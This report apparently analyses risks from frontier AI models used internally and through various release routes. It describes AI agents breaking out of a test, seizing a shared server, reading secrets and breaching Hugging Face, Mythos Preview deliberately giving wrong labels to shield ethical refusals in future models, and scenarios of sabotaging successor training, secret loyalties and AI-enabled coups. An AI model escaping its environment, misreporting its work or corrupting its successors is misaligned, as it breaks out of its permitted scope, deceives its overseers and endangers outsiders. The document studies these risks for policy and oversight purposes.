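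The same events can also be read as a series of ordinary security mistakes. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a shared server. It let a test continue after an alarm and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. People had left working credentials on the open internet. Irregular and its clients didn't check whether a supposedly sealed environment was sealed. Human intruders routinely exploit errors like these, and the well-known remedies are to isolate the machines, limit what each login can do, and monitor the logs.

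These mistakes let the models reach other companies, but they don't explain why the models attacked them. Even in a properly sealed simulation run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in most runs. OpenAI's training records also show that its agents were already probing their surroundings more and more often in training, before the July attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security.

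The warning therefore applies most strongly to OpenAI's research model and Mythos 5. It applies less strongly to the early Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to stop, and to Google's model, which did stop. Grouping these cases together would exaggerate how often models continue after recognising that they have gone too far.

How a developer interprets these incidents affects what it does next. If poor security were the whole problem, the developer would only need to seal its test environments properly. If the models are also inclined to break out, better isolation helps only until a model finds another unknown flaw, so the developer has to change the training as well.

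OpenAI has acted on both readings. It isolated its research machines more strictly, paused some training of its latest models, and began training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. When its reasoning monitors raise an alert of the most severe kind, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and forty minutes after the first alarm, so a pause after 30 minutes might have prevented this. The same rule could have stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, if someone had rated that day's alarm as severe.

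## Internal use, stolen models and the making of successors

Investigators could trace the break-ins of summer 2026 to particular servers and accounts. Other harm from a model in internal use would be harder to trace or undo. If the model helps to build its successor, a fault could pass into a system that millions of people later use. If someone copies the model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back. While only a few insiders have the model, it may give them abilities that outsiders can't match or don't even know about.

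### How much of the work AI already does

A model can affect its successor only if it helps make it. Published figures on how much models contribute are incomplete and come mostly from the companies. Apollo Research noted that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. In 2025, Amodei put the share at Anthropic at about 90%, according to Kwon and Casper, and said that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

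Research takes more than writing code, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. But models now do more than write code. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average.

That doesn't mean research went four times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes on staff work and the other half on waiting for experiments. If the staff work takes a quarter of the time it did, the whole project takes 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the time it did, which makes it only 1.6 times as fast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and 11 of them mentioned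 computing power as a possible limit on automated research.

The spread of faults from one model to the next depends less on the speed of research, because a model that writes most of the training code has many chances to affect its successor even if research goes no faster.

### How a fault could reach the next model

Delaney and colleagues list the places where a model could corrupt the training of a later one. It might write some of the text the new model learns from, or the practice tasks that earn it rewards. It might also work on the training code, grade the new model's answers or help to test it for safety. For a fault to travel from there to the public, five things have to happen:

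1. The current model has a fault, or an aim of its own, that its developers haven't noticed.
2. The developers give it work that affects the next model.
3. The fault or the aim changes that work.
4. Human reviewers and automated checks miss the change.
5. The effect survives the rest of training, and the company releases the new model.

Unnoticed faults are ordinary. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for cheating months before anyone realized what it would lead to. A hidden aim requires more, because the model must have a goal beyond its current task and conceal that goal. Apollo Research calls this scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

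A model can pass an ordinary fault to its successor without intending to. If a model that grades answers gives too much credit to confident ones, it will train its successor to sound confident. To pass on an aim, a model would have to act on it, and there is some evidence that models will. In the labelling test by Lynch and colleagues, Mythos Preview gave far more wrong labels when honest ones threatened to weaken ethical refusals in future models. Many people would sympathise with the value it was protecting, but a developer that relies on a model's labels needs them to be honest even when the model objects to their use.

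Whether reviewers would notice sabotage depends on how much they read and how many changes the sabotage needs. If experts read a random tenth of all changes to the training pipeline and recognise half of the bad ones they read, each bad change has a 95% chance of getting through. If the sabotage needs thirty changes, the chance that all of them get through is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If the experts read everything, they would almost certainly catch at least one of the thirty, but they would still miss a single bad change half the time. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers judge each change independently, though a trick that fools them once may well fool them every time.

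Later training might also remove the effect. If a fault has an even chance of surviving each new generation of models, it has about a 6% chance of lasting through four. But training would strengthen a fault that raises the model's scores, such as skill at fooling a grader, and a model with a hidden aim could reintroduce that aim in each new generation. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of this kind could compound. Most accidental faults will probably fade or be found, so the faults that training rewards are more worrying.

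There is good evidence that models have unnoticed faults and that they work on their successors. Outsiders can be much less sure whether a company would catch a deliberate change, because few of them know how much of the training pipeline human experts still read.

### Borrowed access and stolen weights

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. They gained access partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor.

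SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed an anonymous source's account that the group was still using the model regularly two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim of access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that the company had seen no evidence that its core systems were affected.

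These people were able to use the model, but there is no report that they took its weights. Anthropic or its contractor could therefore still log what they did and cut them off, which would be impossible if they had stolen the weights.

Stealing weights is also harder, because the thief has to move a very large file out of the company unnoticed and then find enough specialised chips to run it. Some developers take advantage of the file's size by limiting how much data can leave their networks. If the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could smuggle out five gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days.

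*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post by one of Delaney's co-authors, rates the leading companies at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping most standard operations by the most capable state hackers would take level 4, and stopping most of the operations that a state treats as a top priority would take level 5. The post also lists two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. One revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company intended, and the other exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

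The Mythos case suggests that a developer's contractors may be less secure than the developer itself. If the anonymous source is right, the intruders did little harm. But they had a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and the public learned about the intrusion from the press.

Delaney and colleagues think the weights of an internal model are probably no easier to steal, and possibly harder, than those of a model the company sells as a hosted service. But the thief may gain more, because an internal model can be more capable than anything on sale, some versions have no safeguards, and defenders elsewhere have had no chance to study it. Kwon and Casper point out that the strongest protections, such as cutting development machines off from the internet, are expensive and slow the work down. A company racing its competitors is therefore tempted to do without them.

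### Whether companies will keep their best models to themselves

The longer a company keeps a model internal, the longer all these risks last. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, some saying it would vary by company.

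The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Another, raised in 10, was the shortage of chips, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own research at the same time. One former company scientist suggested that $100,000 spent on computing might accomplish as much as $1 million spent on researchers' salaries.

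Money was also the main reason given for expecting release. A startup founder argued that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. The possibility that governments would step in came up in seven interviews, and doubts that any company could keep such a secret for long came up in three.

These answers are informed guesses from August and September 2025. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample wasn't random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. By a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for themselves.

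Events since then fit both predictions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, while OpenAI offered Astra to paying customers within days of giving it to its first partners. A company could also do both. One doctoral student expected companies to keep their full models to themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, which would bring in revenue without giving competitors access to the original.

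### A few people with abilities nobody else has

Power concentration came up as a worry in six of the interviews. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could help a small group seize a state. In the past, plotters needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers could refuse to fire, while officials could stall or leak the plan. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters no longer need their cooperation.

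Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey only them. A few engineers might secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to behave normally. Or a small group might have sole use of a system that is far better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The secret loyalty could spread through the same five steps as a hidden aim. It is easier to start, because a person adds it on purpose and training doesn't have to go wrong. If the model builds its successors, the loyalty could eventually reach systems that an army or a ministry uses. Apollo Research describes a less dramatic version, in which a company's automated research lets it build up power that nobody outside detects, and democratic institutions weaken gradually or abruptly.

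There are several reasons to doubt this. Plotters would need sole use of a capability for long enough to matter, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Governments might also intervene. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that "the FBI would raid them". Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, and although they weren't writing about coups, their argument applies here too. Even with a brilliant plan, plotters will still need loyal people until machines do much of the fighting and administration.

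These are good reasons to think that a company couldn't take over a country soon. They are weaker against a plot that starts inside a government, since a head of state already commands an army and could be the one ordering the raid. They also don't apply to smaller abuses. One employee with a version of a model that refuses no requests might be able to launch a large cyberattack without any troops. Delaney and colleagues count such misuse among the main dangers of internal models.

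Restricting access to a model means fewer people can steal or misuse it, but also that fewer people are there to notice if someone does. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

### What the rules require

California and New York have the most explicit laws on internal use. Both require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to check that their safeguards are adequate before they use a model "extensively" in-house. Developers must follow their plans, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for a plan's contents.

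The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal models once a company connects them to its tools and data, though nobody has tested this reading. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Signatories must treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk and guard against theft by insiders or by the model itself.

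The White House relies on promises from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for controls during both training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In October, the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

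| | Main duties on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Published plan; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; protection for staff who report dangers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (law) | Similar plan and summaries; registration with the state, renewed every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
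| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; protection against insiders and against the model's own escape | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety team, outside auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 | The task force has asked for reports |

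The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because models change every few months, an auditor could easily finish assessing a model after the company has replaced it.

### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the American and European rules. One is scope. Neither state law defines "extensively", so it's unclear whether a hundred engineers using a model for a week would count. The problem is clearer in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would ban companies from deploying models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a model used only internally could break the rules for years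 without triggering the ban.

Another gap arises because companies assess a model at fixed times while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January. Throughout February, engineers train it further and connect it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report under the company's own criteria. The European code calls for updates when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the company decides what is material.

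The last gap is that a regulator may have the power to demand documents about a model but no way of knowing that the model exists. New York's register shows the state which companies to ask, but not which models they have. Staff can alert the regulator where the law protects them, as California's does, but they have to recognise the danger and risk their careers.

The White House accord, which came after this analysis, could help with the information gap because its auditors would presumably see internal systems. But they report to a committee of the company's own board, so a regulator might learn nothing from them.

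### What companies could disclose, and the case against it

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the details. They give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds any?
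- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Delaney and colleagues organise their reports around means, motive and opportunity, and apply these to both models and staff. A model's means are its abilities, and tests that tempt it to misbehave could provide evidence of motive. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and how well the company monitors it. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The part about staff would stay confidential, because it could show a disloyal employee where the weak points are.

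That concern about security is the best argument against wider disclosure. If a company describes exactly how it monitors its agents, it also tells intruders, and perhaps the agents, what to avoid. Disclosure can also expose business secrets, because the amount of computing a company uses for internal research can reveal its strategy. Rivals that see this amount rise might speed up their own research.

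Confidential reports to regulators address much of this. Banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already give regulators information that they don't publish. But the regulator then needs secure systems and experts who can understand the reports, and its copies could also be stolen.

Heavier duties could also hinder research, including safety research. Developers make some models without safeguards so that they can test them, and train others to misbehave so that they can study how to prevent it. If every such model needed a full assessment, researchers might make fewer of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests a quick automated check of every internal model, with full assessments and tighter security only for the riskier ones. It also urges companies to ask their staff how stricter security would affect their work.

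Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much staff time their reports would take, though they expect most of it to come at the start. They also warn that a company required to publish its faults may look less hard for them. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false claim would stay on the record. This seems optimistic, because a company that writes its own report can omit a bad impression without stating anything false, and outsiders who can't see the model won't know what is missing.

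Giving outside evaluators direct access to internal models is a better check. Since Charnock and colleagues submitted their paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

Researchers seem more willing to accept transparency than fixed limits. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but they were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objected that defining a red line more precisely makes it less relevant to the danger. Another expected today's thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

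Whether a company should publish information or keep it confidential depends on the information. A detailed account of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it, so that account belongs in a confidential report. Publishing the share of training changes that a human expert reads would reveal little about how the company trains its models, and a sharp fall in that share would be an early sign that faults could be passing to the next model unseen.

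## How the route to release decides who is exposed

A company with a dangerous new model can keep it in-house for months, give a few partners access, sell access to the public, publish the weights, or supply it to an army or a power company. The model's abilities are the same in each case, but the choice affects whom it can hurt, how prepared they are, and whether the company can reverse its decision.

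### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study natural disasters separate the source of harm from the condition of whatever it hits. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this method to threats to human survival and write it as

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. A town is exposed if it is in the earthquake zone, and vulnerable if its buildings would collapse. An earthquake kills nobody in an empty desert and may kill very few people in a well-built city.

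The same division applies to smaller harms, such as an attack on a hospital by someone using a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The attack is the hazard. The hospital is exposed if the attacker can reach its network, and vulnerable if it runs software with an unpatched flaw. It is even more vulnerable if its staff can't treat patients while the computers are down.

Because the factors multiply, a change in one can outweigh an improvement in another. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and attacks two hospitals, at a time when half of all hospitals would have to close if attacked. On average, one closes. A year later, the company releases the model and criminals use it to attack 200 hospitals. Better security has by then cut the share that would have to close from half to one in ten. On average, 20 hospitals still close, because exposure has grown a hundredfold while vulnerability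 has fallen only to a fifth of its earlier level.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some are omissions, such as a flaw that nobody has looked for. Some come from negligence, as when much of the world's infrastructure relies on computer chips that share a known weakness. Others are intentional, as when an intelligence service keeps a flaw secret to use against a rival. Giving defenders a model that finds flaws should help most with omissions. It helps much less with flaws that owners already know about but lack the money or will to fix.

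The comparison with natural disasters has an important limit, because an agent can look for systems to enter, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer can therefore choose a model's initial exposure but can't be sure it will stay the same.

### One model on five routes

If a developer keeps an agent about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview for internal use only, few people can misuse it. The agent could still endanger the developer's own systems, any outsiders it can reach if it escapes, and later users of any model it helps to build. Outsiders within its reach may be less prepared than on any other release route, since people who don't know that such a model exists have no particular reason to hurry with their defences.

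A limited release also exposes the partners' networks and customers. Partners who use the model to look for flaws build up lists of ways into software that millions of people run, and a thief could use such a list until someone fixes the flaws. Firms outside the programme have to protect themselves with weaker models in the meantime. The model can also reach more people than the developer intended, as it did when the Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview.

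Anyone can try to get past the safeguards of a public hosted service, but the developer can still withdraw the model. Anthropic had to do this on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It announced the same day that it had done so, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model at very short notice, but customers who had built products on these two models lost access to them just as quickly.

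Nobody can do the same with open weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. It also mentions that Meta limited its Llama model to researchers who requested it, but someone leaked it online within a week. Open weights help defenders too, including those no developer would choose as a partner.

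In critical infrastructure or the military, a model might have only a dozen users, but it could put at risk a whole city that depends on the power grid, or everyone within range of a weapon. Most of these people won't know about the model, and they can't opt out. Whether the deployment can be undone depends on the operators. Grid operators can switch the model off if they have kept another way to run the grid, but if an army runs its own copy, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

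| Route | Who can use the model | Who is exposed, and to what | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long internal use | The developer's staff | The developer and outsiders, to an agent that escapes; later users, to faults passed on to a successor | It can stop using the model, but can't undo a break-in or recover stolen weights |
| Limited release | Staff of chosen partners | Partners and their customers, to the agent's mistakes; users of flawed software, to leaks of what partners have found | It can close accounts, but partners keep what they have learned |
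| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account | Targets of criminals who get past the safeguards; users, to wrong or harmful answers | It can withdraw the model within a day, but not other models distilled from it |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Anyone a user chooses to attack, with few or no safeguards in the way | No |
| Early use in infrastructure or the military | A few operators | People who depend on the service or are within reach of the weapon, to failures that spread quickly | Sometimes, if it still controls the model and the operators can work without it; deaths and physical damage are permanent |

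The number of users is a poor guide to the number of people exposed. The size of each release step also matters. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, because it worried that people would use the model to produce convincing fake text. Each stage made another set of weights public. OpenAI could watch what people did with one version before deciding on the next, but it could not withdraw a version once it was public.

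### The same abilities in different settings

Stix and colleagues recommend working on a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions because a customer or an official can change these today. There is no agreement yet on which abilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, or how much of each it takes.

Stix and colleagues give a model used by the military as their example of context. If it misreads a word while transcribing archive documents, it misleads a historian, but a similar mistake in a targeting system could kill people. They see more danger in high-stakes settings because a failure there does more damage, and because complicated machinery and short reaction times can turn one failure into many. They do not think a system is necessarily more likely to fail in such settings. For some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever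 the benefits or safeguards.

Some affordances extend a system's reach further than others. An email account lets an agent write to people. An agent that can open cloud computing accounts and manage credentials can also give itself more computers or privileges, so one affordance can lead to several others. Permissions differ in the same way, and permission to run any code on a machine is especially broad because the agent can then act without its user knowing.

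In the hospital example, the affordances and permissions largely determine exposure, while the deployment context determines how badly a failure would hurt patients. A model that summarises X-ray reports doesn't need access to the pharmacy. Stix and colleagues would have the hospital check whether the task requires each affordance, and then list everything else that affordance makes possible.

An evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much a user's permissions can affect what a model will do. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering security professionals its models with different levels of safeguards. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software, and Red Team Access also covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 tasks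 in a cyber evaluation at the first prompt. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

The model was the same each time, so the danger to outsiders depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks who gets which level. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access from individuals such as independent researchers, but reserves the higher levels for organisations.

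Such limits may not last, because they make a system less useful. Stix and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable system may find a way round them. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but the agents that took over OpenAI's package server have since done something very similar.

### How a capability reaches smaller budgets

Keeping a model in-house doesn't stop other people from building one like it. Their main obstacle is the cost of computing power, which falls over time. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

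This happened because the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost about every six and a half months (1/24 + 1/9 ≈ 0.153 halvings a month). The fall from $1,000 to $5 was slightly faster, at about one halving every six months.

Pilz and colleagues express the relation between money and performance as

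*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money invested in computing, *f*ₕ converts it into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ converts those operations into the model's performance, *p*. As chips and algorithms improve, both functions produce more for the same input. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

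As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous capability first costs $100 million to train and that the cost halves every eight months. Someone with $1 million has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of 100, which takes

8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

Someone with $10 million has to wait about 27 months to get a model that first cost $100 million. Meanwhile, the company that spent the $100 million benefits from the performance effect, meaning the same budget buys a stronger model over time. If it spends $100 million again after 53 months, it gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter each new danger first, and may have much stronger models to defend against it by the time others catch up. In practice, the biggest spenders have also kept raising their budgets, which widens the gap.

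How much protection this lead gives depends on the task. Performance on some tasks can barely be improved. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves results very little and smaller firms have caught up. In other fields, attack may be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Hacking can have the same problem, because a criminal needs a model only just good enough to break into a neglected server, while a better model protects the hospital that owns the server only if someone uses it there.

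The 53-month wait also depends on everyone training their own model from scratch. Someone who downloads open weights pays nothing for the training and needs only enough computing to run the model. Distilling a stronger model is also cheaper than repeating the work that produced it. A rival with an equally large budget can train its own model without waiting for costs to fall, and may then publish the weights.

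The lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models is therefore much shorter, at about four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Those figures presumably compare models that people outside the companies can test. If so, any time the closed model spent in internal use adds to the lag, but only the developer can use it to prepare, unless the developer warns others.

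### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

Toner proposes the idea as an alternative to permanently keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. A government can monitor the most advanced models because building them takes enormous computing clusters. Controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder because that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The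 controls would become more invasive and less effective.

A buffer is useful only if people use it to prepare, and much of that work doesn't involve AI. Toner's suggestions, a non-expert's sketch by her own account, include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues classify such measures by where they interrupt the harm. For attacks on infrastructure, international justice agreements could discourage attempts, better cyber defence could stop attempts from succeeding, and backup systems and quick repairs could limit the damage from successful attacks. In Liu's terms, backups and repairs reduce vulnerability even if nobody has found the flaw that lets the attacker in.

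Developers can lengthen a buffer by holding back open versions of new capabilities for some months or years, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because companies' own tests showed that models were close to having this ability.

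Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the necessary changes could take longer than the buffer lasts. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people, because humanity has adapted to dangerous tools before but has no experience of machines more capable than itself.

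This limit matters even for much weaker systems. The buffer is the period when the developer has a capability that others lack, so it does not protect against accidents at the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a period.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use a buffer deliberately when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to fix important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

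The model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations were in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

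In August, Anthropic let business customers have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code. These customers received the findings but couldn't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives defenders much of the model's benefit with far fewer ways to misuse it, though a list of flaws in somebody else's code would still be dangerous. In October, the existing Glasswing members moved to the access level with the fewest safeguards.

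### What the defenders fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. By the time of the update, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

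Anthropic later put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts the flaws they found, not the flaws they fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but doing so also makes the company's strongest evidence of success the hardest to check. Partners have been freer to discuss their findings since Anthropic relaxed its initial confidentiality terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

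Outsiders can follow the open-source part of the project, in which Anthropic itself scans software that anyone can use and that volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

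Critics quote a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, less than 1%. According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the 217 are only the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Neither number covers what companies such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws.

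The 12% is the fairer measure of what happened to the reports, because maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about. It probably understates how many they will eventually fix, because Anthropic added well over half of the ledger's entries after early September and the usual deadline for fixing a flaw before publication is 90 days. The 37,966 is still useful because it includes tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has yet confirmed or reported, and another model of similar ability might find many of them too.

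### Where the project struggled

Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find, but people still had to confirm, report and fix them. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In October, the company said its open-source scanning had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. That month, it launched a scanner that lets maintainers check findings themselves.

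This moves work from a wealthy company to people who may be volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

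Anthropic's own accuracy figure is far better. Outside security firms checked 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. One project can't disprove that average, and the two figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers about a sixth of all findings, and Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it duplicates another or the maintainers decline to fix it. Severity ratings are also a problem, because maintainers with many "urgent" reports and little time need those ratings to be right. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

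More checking before each report would help, but it would slow reporting. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws and verifies each one before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The figure is self-reported and the project is small, but Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in its own, much larger project.

By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Perhaps defenders fixed the others first, or perhaps most weren't worth attacking. The count is consistent with either explanation, and it leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

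The timing is more worrying. If Epoch AI's average lag for cyber capabilities applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar skill would have been due in October or November 2026, about when maintainers had patched an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. Anthropic's forecast would put it between December 2026 and June 2027. A patch also protects nobody until people install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a patch on equipment it can't easily switch off.

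## Whether delaying public release lowers the danger

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which kept the model from most criminals and gave defenders a head start. Its staff continued to use the model. A delay like this reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders but prolongs the period when only a company has the model. People who take AI risks seriously disagree about whether outsider misuse or a company's sole possession of the model is worse.

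### The case for waiting

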